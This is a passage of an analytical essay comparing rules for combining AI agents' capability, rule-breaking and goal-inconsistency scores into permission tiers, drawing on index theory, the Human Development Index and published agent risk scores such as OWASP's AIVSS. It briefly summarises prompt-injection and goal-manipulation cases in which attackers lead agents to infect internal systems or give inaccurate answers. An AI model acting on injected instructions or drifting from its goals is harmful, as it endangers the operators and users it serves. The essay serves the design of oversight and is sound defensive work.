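$$M_p = \left(w_c\,c^p + w_n\,n^p + w_g\,g^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Raising the components to a power makes large values count for more, and taking the root of the weighted total returns the score to the 0 to 100 scale. With an exponent of 2, P's capability of 95 becomes 9,025, while its other two components, 2 and 3, become 4 and 9. The weighted total is about 3,614, and its square root is 60.1. An exponent of 1 gives the additive rule, and as the exponent grows, the score approaches the largest component.

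| Exponent | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 39.5 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 60.1 | 44.6 | 44.3 |
| 5 | 79.1 | 50.5 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 46.3 |
| Limit (maximum) | 95.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |

The exponent has to be above 1 because high values are bad here. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues use exponents below 1, with the minimum as the limit, because high values of their indicators are good.

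A larger exponent also removes the bound on what one component can do. A component with weight $w$ that stands at 100 while the others are 0 gives a score of $100\,w^{1/p}$. For capability this is 40 under the sum, 63 with an exponent of 2 and 83 with an exponent of 5. To block every agent whose capability is at least $v$ when blocking starts at a score of $T$, the weight must satisfy

$$w_c \ge \left(\frac{T}{v}\right)^p$$

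For $v = 95$ and $T = 70$, a component needs a weight of 0.737 to have a veto under the sum, but only 0.543 with an exponent of 2. With an exponent just above 3, the existing weight of 0.4 is enough. Only one component could have a veto under the sum, but with three equal weights and an exponent of 3.6 or more, a value of 95 on any component blocks the agent.

The operator still has to choose the exponent, which determines what P is allowed to do. P acts alone at an exponent of 1, needs approval at 1.05 and is over the blocking threshold at 3.1. The operator can't tell from P's logs which of these exponents is right.

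Some methods avoid committing to one exponent. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero propose an interval from the worst component to the mean. On the risk scale, it runs from 39.5 to 95 for P, 41 to 60 for Q and 44 to 50 for R, and its width shows how uneven each agent's components are. They suggest ranking agents by the mean, which is the fully compensatory end of the interval, while also monitoring the width. P would then rank as the safest agent, with its wide interval as a warning, and the operator would still need a rule for responding to that warning. Fourati instead averages the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1, on a scale where higher is better. This produces a single number, but it depends on the chosen range of exponents much as the original score depended on the exponent.

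The choice of rule matters less for balanced agents. R's score moves only from 44 to 50 across the range of rules. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared rules on ten fictitious countries and found that switching from the arithmetic mean to the minimum changed every country's rank by one or two places. Changing the weights moved countries about as much. These results are only mildly reassuring, because P is much less balanced than most of those countries and a permission system depends on the value of the score as well as the ranking.

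### The geometric mean

As the exponent approaches 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the components instead of adding them. On the safety scale it is

$$G = (100-c)^{0.4}\,(100-n)^{0.3}\,(100-g)^{0.3}$$

P scores about 30, and Q and R both score about 56. Subtracting from 100 gives risks of 70.3 for P, 43.6 for Q and 44.2 for R, so the system blocks P by a narrow margin.

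The formula must use safety values because values near zero pull a geometric mean down sharply, and those values are bad on a safety scale but good on a risk scale. If the operator applied the formula directly to the risks, P would score 10.6, by far the lowest risk of the three, and any agent with zero risk on one component would score 0 overall.

One advantage of the geometric mean is that changing a component's units doesn't change which year scores better. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, uses Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985, when sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, an apparent improvement. With phosphorus in units a tenth as large, it rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls in either case, because a change of unit multiplies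 both years' geometric means by the same factor.

This protection does not cover changes to the zero point. If the operator extended the capability scale so that zero safety lay ten points lower, P's safety value for capability would be 15 instead of 5. P's score would then rise from 30 to 46, and P would need approval instead of being over the blocking threshold.

A component at exactly zero makes the whole product zero. An agent with capability 100 and perfect conduct gets the same score as an agent that is as bad as possible on everything. In the comparison by da Silva Vieira and colleagues, one country had the worst environmental results and another the worst social results. Both scored 0 and tied for last, which concealed that they had failed in different ways. Min-max scaling always produces such zeros, because it assigns a safety value of 0 to the worst agent on each component. Among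 the three agents, P is worst on capability and Q is worst on both conduct components, so both would score 0.

Analysts sometimes replace zeros with a small positive number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. Fourati's scores for the 2025 model GPT-5 cover ten abilities, including long-term memory storage, which scored 0. The arithmetic mean is 58, and the geometric mean is 16 when one millionth replaces the zero. Because the geometric mean takes the tenth root of the product, a replacement ten thousand times as large would have raised it to about 40. That replacement would still have been no more than 1% of the scale.

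### Caps

A cap leaves the additive score unchanged for most agents but limits it when a named component fails. The limit is a maximum on a safety scale and a minimum on a risk scale. At least one published agent score has a cap of this kind. Quadri's limit of 100 only keeps the total on its scale, so it is not a cap in this sense.

Suppose the operator adds a rule that any agent with a capability of 90 or more has a risk score of at least 70. P's score rises from 39.5 to 70, so the system blocks P. Q and R keep their scores of 41 and 44. The rule is easy to explain and doesn't require the operator to distort the weights.

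The difficulty is that the score jumps when capability reaches 90. An agent with P's conduct and a capability of 89 scores 37.1 and is allowed to act alone. With one more point of capability it scores 70, which skips the human-approval tier. Capability estimates are rarely accurate to one point, so near the threshold the decision may depend on how an assessor rated one tool.

The cap also makes the score insensitive to conduct over a wide range. P's non-compliance and inconsistency now add up to 5, and they could reach 106 before its score rose above 70. The maximum has the same weakness, but here it affects only the agents the cap applies to.

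The operator can remove the jump by letting the limit rise gradually with capability, for example with

$$S = \max\left(0.4c + 0.3n + 0.3g,\; 2c - 120\right)$$

P still scores 70. The agent with a capability of 89 now scores 58 and needs approval. Below a capability of about 76, an agent with P's conduct keeps its additive score. Decisions still change abruptly at scores of 40 and 70, as they do under any system of tiers, but a one-point error in capability can move the score by at most two points.

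### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) is probably the best-documented case in public statistics of a change from a sum to a stricter rule. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the index in 1990 to compare countries on health, education and income. It remains prominent, and UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) opens with the finding that the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025.

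Until 2010 the Human Development Index was the arithmetic mean of its three dimensions. UNDP (2010) replaced this with the geometric mean, so that poor performance in any dimension would show directly in the index and the dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes. *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) adds that the new method rewards balanced achievement. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, considers the change arguably the most significant measurement innovation in the 2010 Human Development Report.

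For most countries the effect on the score is modest. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) uses Benin as its worked example, with 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.525. Within education, UNDP still takes the arithmetic mean of adults' years of schooling and children's expected years of schooling. It reasons that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get all their children into school, so full substitution seems right. An agent score could likewise add similar kinds of violation within the non-compliance component and use a stricter rule across components.

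The effect on trade-offs was much larger. Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, asked how much extra income per person would make up for a loss of one year of life expectancy. Let $L$ be life expectancy and $Y$ income per person. The 2010 index measured life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 83.2 years, and the logarithm of income on a scale from \$163 to \$108,211. Differentiating the two versions of the index gives these amounts:

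$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac{Y\,\ln(108{,}211/163)}{83.2-20} \approx 0.10\,Y \qquad\quad \text{geometric: } \frac{Y\,\ln(Y/163)}{L-20}$$

With these scales, a year of life would have been worth about 10% of income in every country under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, its value falls to zero as income approaches \$163, and Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, was barely above that level. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that a year of life there was worth \$0.51, less than 0.3% of income, compared with about \$9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents per person but shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score.

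This follows from the property that UNDP wanted. A geometric mean rises most when the component closest to zero improves. In Zimbabwe that component was income, so a few more cents added as much to the index as another year of life. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argues that the index measures people's capabilities, so its trade-offs do not express the value of a life, and that the large differences between countries mean only that income adds little to capabilities in rich ones. He also notes that the new formula lowered Africa's score from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average, which hardly changes the general picture.

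Ravallion (2010) replies in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that the degree of substitution in an index is entirely a matter of its trade-offs, so UNDP could hardly object to the old trade-offs and then treat the new ones as irrelevant. This seems right even if the index measures only capabilities, since 52 cents is unlikely to expand what a person can do as much as a year of life does.

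Ravallion proposed an alternative that also limits substitution, rather than a return to perfect substitution. It is Chakravarty's generalisation of the old index, and Ravallion considers its trade-offs less objectionable. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

### Trade-off rates for the three agents

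The same calculation is possible for agents. Under a power mean, the fall in non-compliance that offsets a small rise in capability is

$$\frac{\Delta n}{\Delta c} = \frac{w_c}{w_n}\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^{p-1}$$

The geometric mean of the safety values multiplies the ratio of weights by $(100-n)/(100-c)$ instead. The table shows how many points of non-compliance offset one point of capability at each agent's current scores.

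| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Geometric mean of safety values | 26.1 | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | 63.3 | 0.44 | 1.67 |
| Power mean, exponent 5 | 6.8 million | 0.016 | 3.26 |

As the operator intended, P can no longer earn more access through good conduct under the stricter rules, because it has only 2 points of non-compliance left to lose. But these rules also let a small cut in capability offset a large rise in non-compliance. If P gave up one point of capability, its non-compliance could rise from 2 to 16 with an exponent of 2, or to about 56 with an exponent of 5, without changing its score. Few operators would accept an agent that breaks rules in more than half its payment tasks because its access had dropped from 95 to 94.

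For Q, the stricter rules require a smaller reduction in non-compliance to offset added access. Raising its capability from 20 to 30 requires 13.3 fewer points of non-compliance under the sum, 5.8 with an exponent of 2 and only 0.4 with an exponent of 5. An operator who chose the high exponent to be strict about dangerous access would therefore let the agent that breaks the most rules gain more access with almost no improvement in compliance.

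Under the sum, the weights give the trade-off rate, and an operator can test it with one question to the people responsible for the agents. Under the other rules, the rate depends on the agent, so the operator has to calculate it for several real agents, including those with the most uneven component scores, and ask about each.

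## Ranking by priority and rejecting by veto

An operator who finds none of these trade-off rates acceptable can put the components in order of priority instead. Under a lexicographic rule, which works the way a dictionary orders words, the operator compares two agents on the most important component and moves to the next one only if they tie. If capability comes first, then non-compliance, then goal inconsistency, agent $x$ ranks as safer than agent $y$ in three cases:

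- $c_x < c_y$
- $c_x = c_y$ and $n_x < n_y$
- $c_x = c_y$, $n_x = n_y$ and $g_x < g_y$

Q has a capability of 20, R of 50 and P of 95, so if capability comes first, the order from safest to riskiest is Q, R, P. No two tie on capability, so their conduct does not affect the order. If either non-compliance or goal inconsistency comes first, the order reverses to P, R, Q.

Any difference on the first component outweighs all the later ones. An agent with capability 20 that breaks a rule in every task and never keeps to its goal ranks as safer than an agent with capability 21 and perfect conduct. Later components matter only when the earlier ones tie, which is rare on a scale with 101 values. If capability and non-compliance were independent and evenly spread across the scale, non-compliance would matter in about one comparison in a hundred, and goal inconsistency in about one in ten thousand.

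Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that a lexicographic ranking is complete and transitive if the comparisons on each component are. Complete means that any two agents can be compared, and transitive means that if agent A is at least as safe as B, and B is at least as safe as C, then A is at least as safe as C. Mandler also shows that the method needs few questions if each has a yes-or-no answer. For example, three questions in order of priority are enough to divide agents into eight ranks: whether an agent can move money, whether it can alter data, and whether it acts without a human check.

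### Why no score can represent the order on continuous scales

Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents a lexicographic order on continuous scales. Suppose that a function $S$ did so for two components, capability first and then non-compliance, with higher numbers for riskier agents. At any capability $c$, an agent with non-compliance 100 is riskier than one with non-compliance 0, so there is a gap between $S(c,0)$ and $S(c,100)$. The gaps for two different capabilities cannot overlap, because every agent with the higher capability must score above every agent with the lower one.

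Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every value of capability would have its own fraction. But there are too few fractions for this, because a list can include every fraction but no list can include every real number between 0 and 100. The function $S$ therefore cannot exist.

Debreu's later theorem on sums avoids this problem by assuming that preferences do not change abruptly. A lexicographic rule breaks that assumption because it ranks an agent with perfect conduct as safer than a constant rule-breaker of equal capability, but as riskier if its capability is higher by any amount.

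In practice, operators round their measurements. If every component is a whole number from 0 to 100, a weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic order exactly:

$$S = 10201\,c + 101\,n + g$$

Non-compliance and inconsistency together can add at most 10,100 + 100 = 10,200 to the total, one less than a single point of capability adds. Inconsistency alone can add at most 100, one less than a single point of non-compliance adds. P scores 969,300, R 514,130 and Q 210,130.

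Dividing by 10,303, the sum of the weights, puts the scores back on the 0 to 100 scale. The weights become about 0.9901, 0.0098 and 0.0001, and the scores become 94.1 for P, 49.9 for R and 20.4 for Q. With the usual cut-offs, the system blocks P, requires human approval for R and lets Q act alone. On such a scale, the lexicographic rule is an extreme additive rule. It trades 101 points of non-compliance for one point of capability, which is more than the 100 points an agent can have.

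Finer measurement requires more extreme weights. With one decimal place, each component has 1,001 possible values and the weights must be 1,002,001, 1,001 and 1. The weights grow without limit as the steps shrink, which is a practical consequence of Debreu's result.

### Treating small differences as ties

Capability estimates are imprecise, so one fix is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose the operator has three new agents and compares any two of them on non-compliance when their capabilities are within five points of each other.

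| Agent | Capability | Non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| K | 20 | 30 |
| L | 24 | 20 |
| M | 28 | 10 |

K and L are four points apart on capability, which counts as a tie, so L ranks as safer because its conduct is better. M ranks as safer than L for the same reason. But K and M are eight points apart, so capability determines their order and K ranks as safer. The ranking is circular, so an operator who always replaced an agent with a safer one would go from K to L to M and back to K. No score could represent this ranking, because M would have to score below L, L below K, and K below M.

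Tversky (1969) constructed this kind of cycle in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his illustration, an employer choosing between two job applicants picks the more intelligent one if their IQ scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Tversky calls the rule seemingly reasonable, and it is especially appealing when the main measurement is noisy, as it is for AI agents.

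Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. He offered students five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00. He showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so small differences in the odds were easy to neglect. From 18 students, he selected eight whose initial choices suggested the pattern, and each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student preferred the higher prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, yet chose the \$5.00 gamble over the \$4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight showed cycles, and for five the result was statistically significant. When Tversky asked a student who had described this method whether it might lead to cycles, the student did not think so but was not sure.

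*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is still no unambiguous evidence of cycles in individual preferences. This matters for psychology but not much for a permission system, because software that applies the five-point rule will produce a cycle whenever it compares agents like K, L and M.

Fixed bands avoid the cycle. If the operator rounds capability down to the nearest ten, K, L and M all fall in the band from 20 to 29, and M ranks as safest. Mandler's proof covers this version because comparisons between bands are transitive. The drawback is an abrupt change at each edge, so that capabilities of 29 and 30 count as different while 20 and 29 count as the same.

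### The formal meaning of non-compensation

A lexicographic rule uses only the fact that one agent is better than another on a component, and never how much better. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, makes this the definition of non-compensation. Let $B(x,y)$ be the set of components on which $x$ is better than $y$. A rule is non-compensatory in his sense if, whenever

$$B(x,y)=B(z,w) \quad\text{and}\quad B(y,x)=B(w,z),$$

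it ranks $x$ above $y$ exactly when it ranks $z$ above $w$. The same pattern of advantages must always give the same result.

In every pair drawn from P, Q and R, the agent with less access has worse conduct on both measures, so the measures split the same way each time. A rule that meets Fishburn's condition can therefore rank the three only as Q, R, P or as P, R, Q, or leave them all tied. The sum ranks them P, Q, R, so it fails the condition, as expected.

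The maximum gives R, Q, P, so it fails too, although it is non-compensatory by the broader definition used so far. The two definitions give different results here because the sizes of the components determine which component the maximum uses.

A rule can also meet Fishburn's condition and still let good conduct outweigh dangerous access. Suppose the rule ranks as safer whichever agent is better on components with more than half the total weight. Capability has a weight of 0.4 and the conduct components together have 0.6, so P ranks as safer than both Q and R. Fishburn points out that two attributes can jointly outweigh a third that outweighs each of them separately. An operator who adopts a method because it is described in the literature as non-compensatory may therefore end up with P ranked as the safest agent.

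Majorities can also produce cycles without rounding. For example, three agents could have capability, non-compliance and inconsistency scores of (10, 20, 30), (20, 30, 10) and (30, 10, 20). The first beats the second on capability and non-compliance, the second beats the third on capability and inconsistency, and the third beats the first on both conduct components.

Fishburn proved that a rule must be lexicographic if it meets his condition, ranks all agents without cycles (allowing ties) and distinguishes at least three levels on every component. An operator who wants such a ranking must therefore either give one component absolute priority or take the size of differences into account.

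Bouyssou, in *On some properties of outranking relations based on a concordance-discordance principle*, relates results of this kind to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, with components in place of voters. He also shows that weakening the requirements does not help much, because if the options are varied enough, a rule based on majorities of components can avoid cycles only if there is one component where an option that scores worse never ranks above a better one overall.

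*Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (Bouyssou, 1986) had earlier proposed four similar definitions of non-compensation, which differ in how they treat components on which two options tie. Bouyssou apparently hoped to arrange aggregation rules on a scale from less to more compensatory, but a reviewer judged that he was still far from doing so. The disagreement between Fishburn's definition and the broader one suggests why such a scale is hard to build.

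### Screens

An operator deciding on permissions may be able to use a conjunctive screen instead of a ranking. The screen sets a veto threshold for each component and accepts only agents that pass every one. Suppose the limits are 80 for capability and 50 for each conduct component. P fails on capability, Q fails on non-compliance, and R passes.

Applying a cut-off to the maximum is also a screen, since the highest component is below 40 exactly when all three are. A screen with a separate limit for each component needs no weights or comparable scales, and it works equally well for components that are only ordinal.

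A screen has the weakness that it does not measure how close an agent comes to the limits. An agent at 80, 50 and 50 passes despite an additive score of 62, while one with capability 81 and perfect conduct fails despite an additive score of 32.4. A screen is therefore better at excluding agents that are unacceptable for one clear reason than at judging agents that are mediocre in every respect.

### Majorities with a veto

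The ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy and others developed in France from the late 1960s, combine a majority with a veto. Bouyssou compares the principle to voting in *Outranking Methods*. One option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on enough of the criteria and is not too much worse on any of the rest.

Let $r_j(x)$ be the risk of agent $x$ on component $j$, and let the weights $w_j$ sum to 1. In ELECTRE I, the oldest and simplest version, $x$ is at least as safe as $y$ if

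$$\sum_{j:\,r_j(x)\le r_j(y)} w_j \ge s \quad\text{and}\quad r_j(x)-r_j(y)\le v_j \text{ for every } j$$

The first condition, concordance, requires the weights of the components on which $x$ is no worse than $y$ to total at least a chosen majority $s$. The second, the veto, rejects the claim if $x$ is worse than $y$ by more than $v_j$ points on any component $j$, however large the majority. Bouyssou calls $v_j$ a veto threshold, but "veto gap" is a clearer name because $v_j$ limits the difference between two agents rather than the value of one.

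With the usual weights, a required majority of 0.6 and a veto gap of 40 on every component, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Claim | Weight in favour | Largest gap against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is at least as safe as Q | 0.6 | 75 | Vetoed |
| P is at least as safe as R | 0.6 | 45 | Vetoed |
| R is at least as safe as Q | 0.6 | 30 | Accepted |
| Q is at least as safe as P | 0.4 | 58 | No majority |
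| R is at least as safe as P | 0.4 | 38 | No majority |
| Q is at least as safe as R | 0.4 | 20 | No majority |

R ranks as safer than Q, but P is not comparable with either. P has a majority because of its conduct, but its access triggers a veto. Leaving the comparison open is reasonable when the evidence conflicts this much, but the operator still has to decide what P is allowed to do.

The weights here are numbers of votes, not trade-off rates, and Bouyssou notes that their exact values are irrelevant as long as the same groups of components form a majority. An operator may be surprised that raising capability's weight from a third to 0.4 has no effect, because any two of the three components reach the required 0.6 with either set of weights. Raising the required majority to 0.7 does change the result, because the conduct components can then no longer win without capability.

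Bouyssou suggests setting a veto gap by imagining two options. The first is among the worst on one criterion, where the second is among the best, but the first is better on everything else. For agents, the operator could compare an obedient, steady agent that has almost unlimited access with a careless one that has almost none. If the operator accepts that the obedient agent is at least as safe, capability needs no veto. Otherwise, the operator narrows the difference in access until they accept that claim, and sets the veto gap at about that difference. If the acceptable difference varies along the scale, the gap should vary too.

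Later ELECTRE methods also allow for imprecise measurements. In *ELECTRE Methods*, Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) describe two thresholds for each criterion. A difference below the lower threshold counts as a tie, a difference above the higher counts as a clear preference, and anything in between counts as hesitation. They caution that the methods work better with more than five criteria, and they list scoring and intransitivity among the weaknesses. With only three components there are few possible majorities, so ELECTRE may be more useful for comparing agents on a longer list of detailed measures.

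### Ranking agents and sorting them

Many of these difficulties come from comparing agents with each other. Operators need to rank agents by safety when they choose one for a job or decide which to review first. To set permissions, they need to sort agents instead, which means placing each one in a predefined tier.

ELECTRE TRI, the sorting version of the method, compares each option with profiles that define the limits of the categories (Ngo The and Mousseau, 2002). Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020) distinguish these limiting profiles from the central profiles of a later variant, which describe a typical member of each category. An operator may find it easier to describe a typical agent that should be allowed to act alone than the worst agent that should, but a limiting profile shows more directly where permission ends.

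Suppose the limiting profile for acting alone has 39 on every component and the one for human approval has 69. An agent goes into the least restrictive tier whose profile it matches or beats under the two ELECTRE conditions, and the system blocks it if it meets them for neither profile. P has a majority against the acting-alone profile and would act alone without the veto, but its capability score is 56 points above that profile, so the veto applies. Its capability score is only 26 points above the human-approval profile, which is too little to trigger the veto, so P needs human approval. Q and R also need approval because they lack a majority against the acting-alone profile.

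Because the profiles are fixed, the veto gap becomes a fixed limit on the component. No agent with capability above 79 can act alone, whatever its conduct. Cycles between agents no longer matter, and adding a new agent cannot change an existing agent's tier.

*A Totally Non-Compensatory Multi-Criteria Method for Evaluating and Improving Level of Satisfaction* (da Rocha and Costa, 2025) includes a hotel example in which sorting by majority gives a worse result than averaging. Three guests give eight ratings from 1 to 5 on aspects they choose themselves. The ratings include two fives, for the restaurant and room service, and a 1 for cleanliness. The weighted mean is 2.92, which would make the hotel middling. But the method requires ratings with 70% of the weight to be good enough for the middle category. Only 55% meet that standard, so it classifies the hotel as poor.

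Despite the title, the example contains no veto. The hotel's cleanliness rating belongs in the very poor category, but the other seven ratings outweigh it, so the hotel is classed as poor. This may be acceptable for hotels, but a system that sorts agents the same way could let better ratings on other criteria outweigh a finding that an agent has unrestricted access to the bank account.

Corrente and colleagues instead write the limits as if-then rules, which an operator can read without knowing any weights. One of their rules for the Glasgow Coma Scale places a patient in the severe class if the movement response is abnormal extension or worse. They derived this rule from 21 invented patients who had already been classified by the sum of their three test scores, but the sum contains no such veto. A patient with abnormal extension (2), normal speech (5) and spontaneous eye opening (4) would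 score 11, which is moderate. A rule inferred from past scores may reflect only which cases happened to occur, so an operator who wants a veto should write it deliberately.

### Letting access set the highest tier

A simple design combines a veto on access with a compensatory score for conduct. Access alone determines the least restrictive tier an agent may reach, and the conduct score then determines whether the agent gets that tier or a stricter one.

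Number the tiers 1 for acting alone, 2 for human approval and 3 for blocked. Let $T_a(c)$ be 1 if capability is below 40 and 2 otherwise. For conduct, take the average $k = (n+g)/2$ and let $T_b(k)$ be 1 below 40, 2 from 40 to below 70, and 3 from 70 upwards. The agent's tier is the stricter of the two:

$$T = \max\bigl(T_a(c),\,T_b(k)\bigr)$$

| Agent | Tier from access | Average conduct risk | Tier from conduct | Result |
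|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | Human approval |
| Q | 1 | 55 | 2 | Human approval |
| R | 2 | 40 | 2 | Human approval |

All three agents need approval, but for different reasons, so each would need a different change to act without it. Q could do so by improving its conduct enough to bring its average below 40. P's operator would have to remove some of its access, because even a perfect record would not be enough. R would need both less access and slightly better conduct.

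The design is compensatory only where the operator is likely to accept a trade. A steadier agent can make up for a few more violations, but neither steadiness nor fewer violations can offset access. P's record can still earn it lighter review within the approval tier. For example, a person might approve its payments in batches instead of one at a time, as long as they see every payment before it goes out.

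With these cut-offs, however, an agent with P's access would stay in the approval tier until its average conduct risk reached 70, which is too lenient for an agent that moves money. Because agents with more access can do more damage, the operator can set stricter conduct limits for them, for instance by blocking those with capability of 70 or more once their conduct risk reaches 30.

The decision still changes abruptly at a capability of 40. Assessors are less likely to make errors near this limit if they sort agents into a few broad access classes based on concrete permissions, such as whether the agent can move money, than if they estimate capability to the nearest point.

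### The three agents under each rule

The next table uses the same weights and cut-offs as before. For the lexicographic rules, the decisions come from the equivalent weighted sums, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. For the majority rules, they come from the limiting profiles of 39 and 69. P may act alone only under the rules that rank it safest of the three, and most of the other rules rank it riskiest. Q may act alone only when capability has absolute priority.

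| Rule | Safest to riskiest | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | P, Q, R | Alone | Approval | Approval |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | R, Q, P | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Power mean, exponent 5 or 10 | R, Q, P | Blocked | Approval | Approval |
| Maximum | R, Q, P | Blocked | Approval | Approval |
| Geometric mean of safety values | Q, R, P | Blocked | Approval | Approval |
| Sum with a cap for capability | Q, R, P | Blocked | Approval | Approval |
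| Lexicographic, capability first | Q, R, P | Blocked | Alone | Approval |
| Lexicographic, non-compliance first | P, R, Q | Alone | Approval | Approval |
| Majority without a veto | P, R, Q | Alone | Approval | Approval |
| Majority with a veto (ELECTRE) | R before Q; P not comparable | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Screen with limits of 80, 50 and 50 | No ranking | Fails | Fails | Passes |
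| Access sets the highest tier | No ranking | Approval | Approval | Approval |

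## How published AI agent scores combine their components

Published scores for AI agents rarely use one of these rules alone. Most start with a sum and then restrict it with a limit on credit, a multiplier or an override. An agent like P scores high because of its access, so its final score depends largely on how many points its good conduct, or the safeguards around it, can take off.

### A plain sum

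Agents on open platforms such as OpenClaw can install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that outside contributors publish. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, propose a Skill Agentic Risk Score for screening them. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: how easily someone can hijack it with injected instructions ($I$), how sensitive its data is ($D$), how hard its actions are to undo ($U$), how widely the harm from an attack would spread ($R$), and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills ($C$). The score is

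$$\frac{2I + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2R + 2C}{2.7}$$

and runs from 0 to 10. A skill scoring up to 3.9 counts as "Benign", one scoring 4.0 to 6.9 as "Suspicious", and one scoring 7.0 or more as "Malicious". Suspicious skills go to a sandbox for testing, and a final verdict of "Malicious" requires evidence of harmful behaviour from that test.

A skill that sends a fixed emergency alert to the public would get 3 for irreversibility, because nobody can recall the message, and 3 for the spread of harm, because it reaches people outside the organisation. It accepts no free text, handles no private data and adds nothing to other skills, so its other ratings are 0. Its score is 10.5/2.7, or 3.9, and it passes as "Benign" without a sandbox test. A payments skill would score higher, at 5.6, because it also gets 3 for handling payment details. It still falls 4.4 points short of the maximum of 10 because it is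 hard to hijack and adds nothing to other skills.

Hossain and colleagues give irreversibility and data sensitivity the lower weights because these amplify the impact of an attack but are not means of attack. This is a reason to multiply the components instead of adding them, since in the sum, full irreversibility adds 1.7 points whether the skill is easy or impossible to hijack.

The label "Benign" is easier to defend if the aim is only to find skills built to do harm. Hossain and colleagues tested their method on 78 confirmed malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. Because the formula is linear, the average scores can be calculated from the average ratings. They are between 5.1 and 6.6 for the seven kinds of malicious skill and about 1.7 for the harmless ones. The scores separate the two groups well, but the harmless skills averaged only 0.14 for irreversibility and 0.05 for the spread of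 harm. The test therefore included hardly any powerful but honest skills, the case that P represents.

The ratings also depend heavily on which language model does the judging. When four models judged the same set of skills, their median scores were 5.4, 6.7, 5.9 and 0.0. Three models thus rated the typical skill "Suspicious", and the fourth rated it "Benign".

### Limited credit

AEGIS takes at most 10 points off an agent's risk score for a good history. Denial starts at 81, so an agent that scores 91 or more before the deduction stays blocked however good its record is. This limit is much stricter than in the weighted sum used for P, Q and R, where conduct accounts for up to 60 points. The deduction can still change the outcome near a boundary, since an agent that scores 90 before it can drop to 80 and avoid denial.

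OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, uses multiplication instead. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in version 0.8, scores a specific weakness in an agent from 0 to 10. The assessor starts with the weakness's severity $B$ under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. The next step is to rate ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. If $F$ is the total of these ratings, the score is

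$$\mathrm{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10-B)\,\frac{F}{10}\,T\right]M$$

The middle term adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so the agent's features can only raise the score. $T$ is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor $M$ is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

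In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to a public-facing agent, which uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the ten features total 9, so with $T = 0.97$ the score before mitigation is

$$9.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.97 = 9.92$$

OWASP assumes no effective safeguards in its examples and reports a score of 9.9 for this one. Strong mitigation would reduce it to 6.6. The next table shows the scores for this example and two others from OWASP under all three mitigation factors. In the first of those two, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. In the second, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers.

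| Example | No or weak mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.9, Critical | 8.2, High | 6.6, Medium |
| Water supply | 9.2, Critical | 7.6, High | 6.1, Medium |
| Changed goal | 7.1, High | 5.9, Medium | 4.7, Medium |

The highest possible score with strong mitigation is 6.7, and "High" starts at 7.0, so no strongly mitigated weakness can rate "High", however much damage it could do. All ten of OWASP's examples would become "Medium" with strong mitigation. An unprotected assistant that gives inaccurate answers would rank above a well-protected agent that could infect a company's internal systems.

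This may be right if the safeguards work. OWASP reserves the 0.67 factor for validated mitigations that operate consistently under real conditions, and it tells assessors to assume 1 unless they can show otherwise. But the same factor covers very different safeguards. A filter that stops most malicious instructions and a hard limit on payments could both qualify as strong, even though only the limit caps the loss.

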